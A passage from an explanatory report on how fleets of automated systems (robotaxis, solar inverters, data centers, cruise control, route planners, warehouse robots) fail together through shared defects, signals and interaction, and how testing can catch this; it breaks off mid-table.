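The definition also affects how a car is classified. A level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when it reaches its limits, while a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith argues that a car belongs in level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for remote assistance, or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. By that standard, a Waymo car waiting for an answer at a dark intersection would be hard to place in level 4, although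 it carries passengers with nobody at the wheel.

A strict floor could also be dangerous. A car whose cameras have failed on an elevated road may have no better place to stop within reach, and driving blind to the next exit would be worse than stopping. The rule would need exceptions for cars that can't safely drive any further. But many of the cars in the two cities apparently could have done so. Lu's car left the main carriageway once the emergency call system had responded, and Waymo's cars pulled over and parked after the company told them to. Zhu also thought the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. According to the July commentary in 凤凰网, a draft Chinese standard completed in June would require a car to cope using its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

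A minimum standard would still apply to each car separately, so a hundred cars could each pull over in an acceptable place and together fill the street in front of a hospital. Smith notes that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another, so staff may have to free them in a certain order. He and Matthew Wansley, also a law professor, have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

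### Waymo's reply and its fixes

Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. It told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address, and it listed two changes. An internal alarm now goes off when requests about dead traffic lights spike. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces requests.

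Reducing requests helps more than adding a few workers. In the queue example, if each car requested help after 100 minutes of driving instead of ten, the same ten workers could keep up with 1,010 cars instead of 110. The drawback is that cars must handle more intersections without the human confirmation Waymo used to want. Their record on December 20 suggests that they usually can, though Waymo has not said how many of the 7,000 crossings they made without a request.

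The alarm has to work fast to be of much use. In the example, half the fleet is standing still after eight minutes, and in San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests rose.

Both changes address dead traffic lights, but the next mass stoppage had a different trigger. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter in which Lurie wrote that Waymo's cars struggled with the growing crowds and traffic, and were immobilized in travel lanes by the end of the show. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that some had run out of battery power. Nobody has shown that the remote staff were overloaded again. The cars were also not the only problem, as the city's transit agency apologized for its own failures that evening.

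Mayor Lurie also cited reports that the manual overrides, which should let emergency workers move a stopped car, had not worked as designed. If so, a backup that Waymo had trained thousands of emergency workers to use was unreliable during the kind of event it was meant for. He wants companies to prove before deployment that their cars can handle such events. Waymo replied that it had successfully served the Super Bowl, World Cup games and other big events in the city.

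Smith called July 4 an early warning sign in an interview for ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He would accept keeping the cars away from some big events for now, but not permanently, because hospital staff and night workers also have to travel on those days. Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026) reports that in August the Commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California.

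## Buildings that respond to the same signal together

Heat pumps, solar panels and data centers can together disturb an electricity grid even if none of them is defective and every service they depend on is working. This happens when many controllers follow the same rule and receive the same signal, such as the time of day, a price or a change in the grid.

### Why grids depend on staggered demand

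Power stations have to generate as much electricity as customers are using, second by second. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal value, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises.

Grid companies do not build for every appliance running at once, because appliances normally start and stop at different times. Consider a million heat pumps that each draw 3 kW and run a third of the time. On average they draw 1 GW. If they run independently, the number running at any moment has a standard deviation of

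√(1,000,000 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 471

which is only 1.4 MW of demand. But if one signal switches them all on, they draw 3 GW.

For the grid, this jump of 2 GW is like suddenly losing 2 GW of power stations. The European Union rule, which the Spanish regulator CNMC reproduces, has grid operators in continental Europe plan for a sudden imbalance of 3 GW in either direction. The heat pumps would therefore use up two-thirds of the reserve, and the grid should survive if nothing else large goes wrong in the same few minutes. The reserve acts in proportion to the change in frequency and is fully in use at 0.2 Hz, which gives a rough estimate of the effect at different scales:

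| Heat pumps | Usual demand | Demand if all run | Jump | Fall in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 MW | 2 MW | 0.0001 Hz |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 300 MW | 200 MW | 0.01 Hz |
| 1,000,000 | 1 GW | 3 GW | 2 GW | 0.13 Hz |
| 1,500,000 | 1.5 GW | 4.5 GW | 3 GW | 0.2 Hz |

When a company tests its controller in 1,000 homes, demand changes by about 2 MW, which is too little to distinguish the effect on grid frequency from ordinary fluctuations. Engineers could see from the meters that all the heat pumps started together, and multiply by 1,000 to estimate the jump in demand from a million homes. But they would have to be looking for this, and such trials usually measure comfort and energy bills. Even if they made the estimate, the trial could not show how power stations and other customers' equipment would react to a jump of 2 GW.

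A small trial can reveal problems on the local grid if the homes are close together. Thirty of these heat pumps on one street normally draw about 30 kW in total, but they draw 90 kW if they all run at once, which may overload the street's transformer. A company that scatters its trial homes across a country would miss this.

Smart thermostats could cause a shared peak just by following a schedule. Suppose 300,000 of the million homes keep a factory setting that lets the house cool overnight and restores the temperature at 6 a.m. If their heat pumps were off until then, the pumps add 900 MW almost at once and run much longer than usual because the houses are cold. Something similar can happen on a hot afternoon if a utility pays customers to let it switch off their air conditioners for two hours, then lets them all restart in the same minute. Nearly all the houses are too warm by then, so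 their air conditioners start together.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, has noted that the 3 GW reserve proved sufficient in the recent past. In January 2025, regulators approved a new probabilistic method for sizing the reserve, according to ENTSO-E (2025). The goal is for the reserve to fall short no more than once in 20 years. Such a calculation can greatly underestimate the risk of a shortfall if it treats devices that follow the same rule as independent.

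### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. From 2005 and 2006, German rules required generators on low-voltage networks, including rooftop solar systems, to switch off immediately if the grid frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. This made sense for each system, because a high frequency means too much generation. Solar power was negligible when the rule began, according to Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys. By the summer of 2012, Germany had about 31 GW of it, around 70% on low-voltage networks.

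The German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* reports that Ecofys calculated that solar systems with a capacity of about 9 GW could shut down abruptly on a sunny day. That is three times the European reserve, so a modest surplus of power could have become a severe shortage within moments. The ministry could not rule out a blackout. If all the inverters reconnected at the same moment when the frequency recovered, they could also push it back above 50.2 Hz and shut down again, which DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* calls the yo-yo effect.

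Each inverter would have passed a test of the rule by switching off at 50.2 Hz. DNV, a testing and certification company, argues that testing a single inverter could not have revealed the problem, but that testing inverters connected to a simulated grid would have. DNV sells such tests, so it has an interest in saying this. A calculation on paper was enough to find the problem, because the rule was public and the growth of solar power was well known.

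Correcting the settings took much longer than finding the problem. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by a German forum for grid technology, estimated that about 315,000 existing systems needed new settings, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million, or about €200 to €560 each. Technicians would have to visit most of them, since remote changes were often possible only for systems well above 100 kW. FNN expected the work to take about three years. By August 2014 Germany had retrofitted about 200,000 systems, but pv magazine (2014) reported that the work was delayed because so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to take part.

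FNN proposed giving some inverters different shut-off frequencies, spread at random across inverter types, so that they would switch off in groups. The others would reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. If each inverter cuts its output by 4% for every 0.1 Hz above 50.2 Hz, a rise to 50.3 Hz removes 360 MW of the 9 GW instead of all of it. Gradual reduction has been mandatory for new inverters across Europe since 2018 and has helped to stabilize the grid in some cases, according to Clean Energy Wire. To prevent a rebound, inverters that have switched off completely wait until the grid has been stable for at least a minute, then increase their output by 10% of their rated power per minute, according to pv Europe.

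These corrections came before Germany's solar fleet grew much larger. Its capacity passed 100 GW in 2024, according to *The challenge of solar peaks* (2025) by the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator. The engineers also found the opposite problem at 49.5 Hz, where 27 GW of wind, biomass and other plants would have switched off when the grid was already short of power. In December 2014 the German cabinet adopted rules for retrofitting about 21,000 of these plants, according to BMWi.

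### The Blue Cut fire

In California in 2016, inverters responded to a frequency change that had not happened, whereas the German inverters would have responded correctly to a real one. On August 16, the Blue Cut fire caused 15 faults, such as short circuits, on transmission lines northeast of Los Angeles. During one fault, solar plants cut their output by 1,178 MW, although the fault had not disconnected any of them from the grid.

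The fullest account is the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's large grids. The fault lasted about 41 milliseconds and distorted the voltage, and some inverters calculated from the distorted wave that the frequency had fallen to 57 Hz or less. The actual frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, even after the solar plants had dropped out. The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz, less than the length of one cycle. This miscalculation accounted for about 700 MW of the lost power, and another 450 MW came from inverters that paused because the voltage was too low.

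A NERC standard listed an instantaneous shutdown at 57 Hz. Many manufacturers believed this was a requirement, and several designed their inverters to follow it. NERC's report recommended clarifying that inverters may shut down at that frequency but don't have to. A grid operator that bought from several companies to avoid a common defect could still have ended up with inverters that all shut down at the same frequency.

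Engineers could have found the false reading by feeding a distorted voltage to one inverter in a laboratory. In that sense, Blue Cut also belongs with the shared software defects. But the test would not have shown how many plants a single fault would affect. After the fire, the utility and California's grid operator knew what to look for and counted 11 such losses by May 2017, including four on the day of the fire.

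The manufacturers recommended a short delay so that their inverters would ignore brief distortions. NERC also recommended that inverters that pause during a voltage dip wait no more than five seconds before restoring their output. These changes addressed known causes, but large joint losses continued. Another fire led to a loss of about 900 MW in October 2017, according to NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018). In March 2024, a fault led to the loss of 1,046 MW from 28 solar and wind units. WECC, the reliability organization for the western grid, examined several losses from that year with NERC, and this was the largest.

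### Data centers in Virginia

Data centers protect their servers with batteries and generators. If the grid voltage dips, the batteries take over at once, and in many designs the building returns to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Switching to backup power protects the data center's customers, but it also suddenly reduces demand on the grid, leaving power stations generating more electricity than is being used.

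On July 10, 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line in Virginia, and data centers drawing about 1,500 MW left the grid, although the utility had not disconnected any of them. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces most of the loss to two automatic routines. The utility's equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, as it normally does because many faults are temporary. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another voltage dip, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Many data centers had a routine that counted dips and, after three within a minute, typically moved the building to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

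Based on the times in NERC's review, a typical counter would never have reached three if the utility's equipment had waited another minute before its second round of attempts, or if the data centers had counted dips within a 15-second window instead of a one-minute window. An engineer testing one data center could simulate three dips, see the building switch smoothly to its generators, and record a success.

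After a much larger event in the same region, Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, argued in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied standard designs from one campus to the next, and nobody had coordinated those designs with the utilities' equipment.

On July 22, 2026, at 7:56 a.m., part of a transmission line in Northern Virginia pulled loose, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid voltage, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW of load disconnected because the voltage was too high, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. PJM, the regional grid operator, puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two preliminary figures. Its total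 demand fell by almost 4%, a loss larger than the 3 GW imbalance that the European reserve has to cover.

Interaction between the data centers caused the second wave. A trial with a few buildings could not have revealed it, because a few buildings cannot raise a regional grid's voltage.

The grid coped well. PJM and the local utility, Dominion, report in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) that the frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, that PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and that the data centers returned within half an hour. But the next event could be larger, because the area's two main clusters of data centers have maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, or about 6,400 MW if both peaked at once.

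### What grid authorities found in 2025 and 2026

The Virginia events were the largest of many. During 2025, data centers twice dropped more than 1,000 MW of load at once and many more times dropped over 100 MW, according to NERC figures cited by the American Public Power Association. Utility Dive reports that one loss in February 2025 was 1,800 MW. A January review (NERC, 2026) covers cryptocurrency mines that also reduced their load during voltage dips, although the utilities' equipment had cleared the faults normally.

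NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that such reductions happen within seconds and leave operators little or no room to respond. Operators can restore the balance afterwards, but they cannot stop the data centers from dropping off the grid. Protection therefore has to come from settings or reserves that are in place before the fault occurs.

NERC asked grid companies how they were handling large computing loads and found that they generally lacked sufficient procedures. In May 2026 it issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, with seven recommended actions for grid companies. These include collecting each data center's backup settings, studying how much load one fault could remove, and installing recorders that capture what happens during a fault. The alert also recommends testing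 new data centers, where possible, by raising and lowering the voltage by at least 10% while the computers are running. This test could still miss the problem from July 2024, when the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal and the number of dips mattered more than the depth of any one dip.

Companies do not have to follow the alert, but regulators are introducing binding rules. Since August 1, 2026, Texas has required large computing loads to stay connected through specified voltage dips, according to Savalia. In September, PJM proposed that data centers stay connected during faults that the grid's protection clears normally. One of its directors called the current practice "unsustainable", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). Federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first standards for such loads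 by the end of 2026, but NERC does not expect to include limits for staying connected until 2027.

Savalia supports such requirements but warns that some existing data centers cannot meet them. Some buildings need only new settings, but others need new equipment, which can take years. Companies also have to let voltage disturbances reach further into their buildings. Disconnecting from the grid early has almost no downside for the owner of a single data center, while staying connected puts servers at risk. Owners therefore have little reason to change their settings unless a rule or contract requires it.

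### Fixed settings and controllers that learn

The controllers in the German, Californian and Virginian cases were autonomous only in the looser sense, because they didn't learn or plan anything. The inverters compared a measurement with a fixed limit, and the data centers' routine counted to three. A smart thermostat is autonomous in a stronger sense if it learns when people are at home, or plans the heating around the weather and the price of electricity.

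These more capable controllers can also act in unison. If a million copies of one planning program receive the same price forecast, they may all choose the same cheap hour and start more punctually than a million people would. Learning could also spread demand out, since households differ in their habits and their houses cool at different speeds. The result depends on how much weight the program gives to the individual home relative to the shared price.

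A fixed rule is easier to check than learned behavior. German engineers could read the 50.2 Hz threshold in a document, add up the capacity of the affected solar systems and compare the total with the reserve. A program that has learned its behavior may have no such threshold written down. Its developers would have to run many copies with the same inputs, add up the results and repeat the test after every update.

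Random delays would slow the rise in demand from the million heat pumps, but might not lower the peak. If each one waits a random time of up to 15 minutes to start, demand rises by about 2 MW a second instead of by 2 GW at once, which gives power stations time to increase their output. But if every heat pump runs for more than 15 minutes, all of them are running at the end of that period, and demand still reaches 3 GW. Heat pumps that run for 20 minutes would have to spread their starts over an hour to keep demand at about 1 GW.

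According to ENTSO-E, European officials are also drafting connection rules for heat pumps and car chargers, including the frequency and voltage ranges they must handle. These ranges can keep the devices from all disconnecting during a disturbance, but they do not prevent large numbers of heat pumps from starting at the same time, such as 6 a.m.

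## Traffic waves and robot warehouses: failures that arise from interaction

On a busy highway, a driver slows by 1 km/h for a moment. The driver behind notices late and brakes a little harder, and so does the next one. A few kilometers back, cars come to a standstill, although none of them has a defect and they received no common signal to stop. Automated cars can cause the same kind of jam, and warehouse robots can block one another similarly. These failures depend on the number of machines and how closely they are packed.

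### How a small slowdown becomes a jam

The gain, g, is the size of one car's speed drop divided by the drop of the car ahead of it. If the first car slows by d and all the cars behind it have the same gain, the nth follower slows by

d × g^n

With a gain below 1, the disturbance fades. With a gain above 1, it grows from car to car, which engineers call string instability. If the first car slows by 1 km/h, the followers slow by these amounts:

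| Follower | Gain of 0.95 | Gain of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.95 km/h | 1.05 km/h |
| 3rd | 0.86 km/h | 1.16 km/h |
| 10th | 0.60 km/h | 1.6 km/h |
| 50th | 0.08 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 100th | 0.006 km/h | 132 km/h |

With a gain of 1.05, the drop in speed grows by only 16% over three followers, so a slight hill could hide the growth in a test of that size. By the hundredth follower, the drop has grown about 130-fold. In traffic moving at 100 km/h, cars stop from about the 95th follower on, roughly 4 km behind the driver who first slowed down.

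In principle, engineers can discover a gain above 1 with two cars instead of 100, if they measure the gain and don't just check that the second car keeps a safe distance. But a real car's gain changes with its speed and with how quickly the car ahead changes speed.

### Testing for waves with real cars

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed that human drivers can produce a jam without any obstacle. They spaced 22 cars evenly around a circular track and asked the drivers to keep to 30 km/h. *Odds Are You Are Responsible for that Traffic Slowdown* (Jericho, 2026) gives the track's length as 250 yards, which left each car about 10 meters of road, including its own length. Small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop, and the jam then traveled backward around the ring. A ring has no last car, so a disturbance keeps passing through the same 22 drivers. A straight road would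 need a much longer line of cars to show the same growth.

Adaptive cruise control might be expected to do better than people. It holds a speed that the driver has chosen, or a set gap if there is a slower car ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the tests, one car followed a lead car that changed its speed on a fixed schedule, for example between 55 and 49 mph. From these runs the researchers estimated how each model reacts, using a formula for its acceleration:

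k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus the distance the car covers in h seconds. If the sensors had no delay, every small disturbance would fade only if

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

A car can meet this condition by reacting strongly to the car ahead or by keeping a long gap, but sensor delay makes it harder to meet. All seven models were string unstable. With the researchers' estimates, the left side is between 0.3 and 0.9 for these models at both their shortest and longest following settings.

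The researchers then had seven identical cars follow a lead car at 50 mph, with cruise control at the shortest following setting. The lead car slowed by 6 mph, and each car behind it slowed more than the one ahead. The seventh had slowed by 25 mph when it reached its cruise control's minimum speed of 25 mph, and the system switched off, leaving the driver in charge. On average, each car slowed about 1.23 times as much as the one ahead. At that rate, an eleventh follower would have come to a stop.

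The two-car tests had correctly revealed the instability but understated it. When Gunter and colleagues used those tests to simulate the same line of cars, the last car slowed only to just under 34 mph. In their simulations, one car model's cruise control switched off in lines of more than four cars, while another's kept working in lines of up to 15, so no single small number of test cars would suit every model.

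Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that a 2015 electric car's cruise control was unstable but could still damp some disturbances in moderately long lines of cars. For the model in the eight-car test, the estimates imply that speed changes fade if they repeat more often than about every 19 seconds, and grow fastest if they repeat about every 35 seconds. An engineer who tested only quick changes would wrongly conclude that the car was stable.

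These results are for cars from 2018 and earlier, and manufacturers may have improved their systems since. The researchers also note that cruise control might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do.

### A few cars can calm a wave

Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the ring experiment with 21 cars on a 260-meter track (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). They asked the drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, and the first wave appeared after 79 seconds. One car then switched to a controller that held a steady speed and slowed only when safety required it.

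At a target speed of 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), almost exactly the traffic's average speed, the standard deviation of the cars' speeds fell by 81% and their fuel consumption fell by 43%. Hard braking fell from 8.6 events per vehicle per kilometer to 0.1, and traffic flow rose by 14%. A trained human driver who held a steady speed in the same way cut the variation in speeds by about half, so steady driving helps even without automation.

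But the target speed has to be right. When the researchers raised it to 8 m/s, slightly above the average, the wave began to return. If a company sent a slightly wrong target speed to a whole fleet of such cars, the benefit could be lost everywhere at once.

The largest trial on a public road took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe how a server sent target speeds over the mobile network to 100 cars with modified cruise control. Drivers had the system switched on 38% of the time on November 16 and 78% of the time the next day. As the researchers expected with so few controlled cars, the waves did not disappear. One wave weakened as it passed two cars with active controllers, grew again as it passed four whose controllers were off, and weakened once more when it reached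 several active ones. The researchers call this observation an anecdote, though it fits the theory.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives a more precise measurement from one car in the trial, comparing the traffic in front of it with the traffic behind it. The variance of speeds was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind the car, though the waves began to reappear after about 600 m. If there is a car every 20 m in dense traffic, one car in 30 would need such a controller to cover a lane without gaps. That is close to the 1 to 3% the researchers expected in the trial, but their result comes from one car on one morning.

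In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues used nine weeks of rush-hour data from the same highway to calculate how much smoother driving could reduce emissions. They replaced each car's recorded journey with a smoother one that took the same time and never fell more than 0.1 mile behind the original. Passenger cars would emit 10 to 14% less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane, and the reduction for trucks would be about twice as large.

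This is a calculation of what is possible, and no fleet has achieved it. Ji and colleagues say the real-world potential at scale is largely unquantified. They note that the ring experiments had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as ordinary highways. When a car leaves a large gap to absorb a wave, other drivers may cut in or tailgate, and researchers have seen both in field tests. A few well-controlled cars can damp waves on a ring, and probably for several hundred meters on a highway, but nobody knows what thousands of them would do over months.

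### When every car takes the same detour

Cars can also cause a jam by all taking the same route. Suppose closing a highway diverts 3,000 cars an hour. The fastest detour is a side road that can carry 1,000 an hour, and a slower road could take the rest. If all the cars use one route planner, they all turn onto the side road until the queue appears in the planner's traffic data. If the data are five minutes old, 250 cars have turned off by then and 167 are still waiting, so the last one needs ten minutes to get through. If the data are ten minutes old, the last car needs 20 minutes. The planner may then send every car to the slower road until that fills up too.

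A trial with 30 cars an hour would not reveal this, because the side road is the fastest route for 30 cars. The delays are realistic, since Lee and colleagues cite lags of three to five minutes, and sometimes ten, in the commercial traffic data they used in Nashville. They also had to avoid causing a jam themselves. They considered sending all 100 cars around the same loop, but expected this to overload an exit ramp and possibly back traffic up onto the highway, so they split the cars between two partly separate routes.

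A shared planner can also spread traffic out. Google researchers tried this in ten American cities by using Google Maps to reroute a small share of drivers, according to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026).

*Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes* (Feldman, Dant and Lutters, 2018) illustrates herding with a fictional wildfire that closes a Los Angeles freeway. The cars' route planners find an open road over a ridge, but it leads through burning neighborhoods that are not yet on the map. The cars cannot recognize a wall of flame, so thousands of them drive into it, and three or four a second leave the road.

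The story is based on a computer model of how opinions form, in which simulated agents move through a space of beliefs. The agents wander separately when they influence one another weakly, but move as one block when the influence is strong. Feldman and colleagues call this a stampede, and adding a few agents that behave differently can slow or divert it. The model contains no cars or roads, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely such an accident is. The rate in the story is also far too high for a small road, since an ordinary lane carries at most about 2,000 cars an hour, or roughly one every two seconds.

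During a fire in Bel-Air in December 2017, Los Angeles police asked drivers not to use navigation apps, because the apps were directing them to empty streets in neighborhoods that were on fire. The streets were empty because people had fled, but the apps rated them as a good way around the traffic.

Feldman and colleagues recommend diversity. In their second version of the story, a cheap, badly made car of another model breaks down in front of the fire and blocks the road, so the planners send everyone else another way. That outcome was lucky, because the same car could have trapped people if it had stopped behind them. Using different models of car also offers little protection if they all get their routes from the same planner or map.

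### Robotaxis in each other's way

*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the San Francisco gridlock of July 4, 2026, and that crews had to tow several with empty batteries. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes videos of Waymo cars lined up along the streets and others stopped in intersections full of pedestrians. People at the scene saw cars stand still for as long as 20 minutes, and clearing them all took several hours.

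Jams and empty batteries can make each other worse. Suppose an electric car enters a jam with 8 kWh left and uses 4 kW for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. It can wait for two hours, which is how long one resident told reporters he had sat in traffic that night. When the battery is empty, the car blocks its lane until a tow truck gets through the same jam, while the cars behind it use up their own charge. Engineers could measure the two hours by parking one car with everything switched on, but they could not learn from that car how long a jam would last.

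It is unclear how many of the cars were waiting for another Waymo car and how many for pedestrians or human drivers. The cars stood in lines, so some were probably blocking one another, as in the December 2025 blackout. When that happens, staff have to free them in the right order, which Smith thinks may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent. If ten cars stand in a line and remote staff, who may already be overloaded, answer requests from the nine at the back first, none of those nine can move.

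Cars can also block one another in a circle. Suppose the four one-way streets around a city block are full, and the first car in each street needs a space in the next street. None of the cars can move, although each could if it had five meters of free road ahead. Warehouse engineers have to prevent the same problem among robots.

### How robots share a warehouse floor

Some warehouse robots drive under shelves and carry them, while others run on rails on top of a dense block of storage bins and lift the bins out from above. In both cases, a central program called the site controller usually treats the floor as a grid of cells. It picks a robot for each job, plans a route and reserves the next few cells for that robot alone. When the robot reports that it has left a cell, the controller can reserve that cell for another robot. Two robots can't collide as long as each is where the controller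 has recorded it and moves only into cells reserved for it.

Reservations prevent collisions but make another failure possible. If four robots stand in a square and each needs the cell that the next one occupies, they all wait forever, which computer scientists call a deadlock. Edward Coffman and colleagues described in 1971 how deadlocks arise among computer programs: each program holds something the others can't share, keeps it while waiting for more, can't be forced to give it up, and is part of a closed circle of programs waiting for one another. Robots can't share a cell either, so controllers mostly try to prevent the circle of waiting.

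Deadlocks become much more likely as the floor fills up. For a rough estimate, take a floor of 100 by 100 cells in which every row and column is a one-way aisle and neighboring aisles run in opposite directions. In about 4,900 of the two-by-two squares, the aisles form a circle. Robots occupy a random share p of the cells, and each is equally likely to go straight on or turn. A square is deadlocked if it has a robot in all four cells, which has a probability of p⁴, and all four want to continue around the circle, which has a probability of 1/16. The average number of deadlocked squares in such a random arrangement is therefore

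4,900 × p⁴ / 16

| Robots | Share of cells occupied | Average number of deadlocked squares |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 40% | 8 |

Twice as many robots produce 16 times as many deadlocks. Real controllers do much better, because they can reroute a robot or refuse a move that would complete a circle of robots blocking each other. But a refused robot has to wait, and refusals are more common on a crowded floor. In a simple model where a robot moves only if the cell ahead is empty, total movement is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the fraction of cells that are full. Movement peaks when half the cells are full. Beyond that, each extra robot lowers the output of the whole site, even if the robot works perfectly.

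A company that tests 50 robots on the full floor would see deadlocks 160,000 times less often than with 1,000 robots. Testing ten robots in a hall of 100 cells would work much better, because they would be as crowded as 1,000 robots on the full floor. Deadlocks would be only about 120 times rarer, so four months in the small hall would produce about as many as one day at the full site. The small hall would still not reproduce some larger jams, such as a queue at a packing station that backs up into the main aisles and blocks robots heading elsewhere.

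### When a whole site stops

Robots that depend on reservations have to stop if the site controller fails, because driving on would risk a collision. One server fault can therefore halt hundreds of working robots. Staff may then have to confirm where every robot is before they restart the system, since the controller could otherwise reserve an occupied cell for another robot.

Factories depend on central computers too. On August 29, 2023, Toyota halted all 14 of its assembly plants in Japan because the system that processes orders for parts had failed. The machines on the assembly lines were not faulty, but they had no parts to work on. Toyota said that some of its servers had run out of disk space during maintenance, and that it could not switch to the backup because it ran on the same system and had failed in the same way.

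Industrial robots on a production line also depend on their neighbors. In a car factory, bodies may pass from one welding robot to the next with little storage room in between. If any stopped robot stops the line, a line of 50 robots that each work 99.9% of the time runs about 95% of the time, and a line of 200 runs about 82% of the time. Factories therefore leave room for a few waiting parts between sections, so one section can keep working while engineers repair another.

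Stops that protect people can also take up a larger share of working time as a site grows. Suppose each robot drops something or gets stuck once every 500 hours, and all the robots must then stand still for five minutes while a worker is on the floor. With ten robots, this happens about once every 50 hours and hardly matters. With 1,000 robots, it happens twice an hour, and the site loses a sixth of its working time. If the controller can close one of 20 zones instead of the whole floor, the loss falls below 1%. A trial with ten robots would correctly measure how often a robot gets stuck, but the company could easily overlook the need for zones.

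The British online grocer Ocado had a more serious accident at its warehouse in Erith, southeast London, on July 16, 2021. Three robots collided on top of the storage grid and started a fire, according to the company. About 100 firefighters fought the fire. It damaged less than 1% of the grid, but Ocado had to cancel orders and close the site, which could handle around 150,000 orders a week.

The collision explains the fire, but not why the controller let three robots meet. A wrongly recorded position, a mechanical fault or a programming error could each have caused the collision, and each would require different tests. Ocado had already lost its Andover warehouse in February 2019, when an electrical fault in a charging unit set one robot alight and the fire spread. Engineers can find a faulty charging unit by testing one robot. They could also crash three robots together to see whether they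 burn, but that would not show how often such collisions happen in service, which depends on how many robots share the grid and on the program that directs them.

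## How far simulation, staged release and field data close the gap

The case against relying on tests mostly concerns tests in which a few machines run for a while without failing. Companies can also send an update to a small part of the fleet first and withdraw it within hours, or record faults in millions of cars already in service. They can simulate streets on which every car runs the same software, and cut off a service on purpose to see what the cars do.

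Such methods have worked, or could have, for each of the four ways failures become linked, without anyone having to run a full fleet for centuries. Tesla caught its false-braking defect in 2021, when only about 11,700 cars were due to get the update. German engineers calculated what the 50.2 Hz rule could do before it caused any blackout. Gunter and colleagues detected string instability with two cars. A company can also use measurements from a few cars to predict when its remote staff will fall behind.

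Simulation, staged release and field data can detect correlated failures that engineers have seen in a few machines or thought of in advance. Failures that nobody has seen or thought of are harder to detect, and each method misses different ones.

| Method | Shared defect | Shared service | Shared response to a signal | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Yes, if the trigger occurs during the trial | Outages in that period, but few overloads | Only if engineers add up the machines' actions | Rarely, because the cars seldom meet |
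| Field data | Yes, if it strikes cars one at a time | Only outages and overloads that have happened | Only for signals that have occurred | Yes, at the fleet's present size |
| Simulation | Yes, if it includes the trigger | Only if it includes the service | Yes, if it includes the signal | Yes, if it includes enough machines |
| Disruption drill | Only faults in how cars handle the disruption | Yes | Yes, if the company sends the signal | Partly |

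### Ten thousand cars for 14 days

Suppose a company with 10 million cars sends an update to 10,000 of them and waits 14 days before sending it to more. The first group accumulates 140,000 vehicle-days. By the rule of three, the trial has at least a 95% chance of revealing a defect that occurs at random at a rate above 3 per 140,000 vehicle-days, or about 2 per 100,000.

| How often the defect strikes each car | Chance that the trial reveals it | Cars affected per day in the full fleet |
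|---|---|---|
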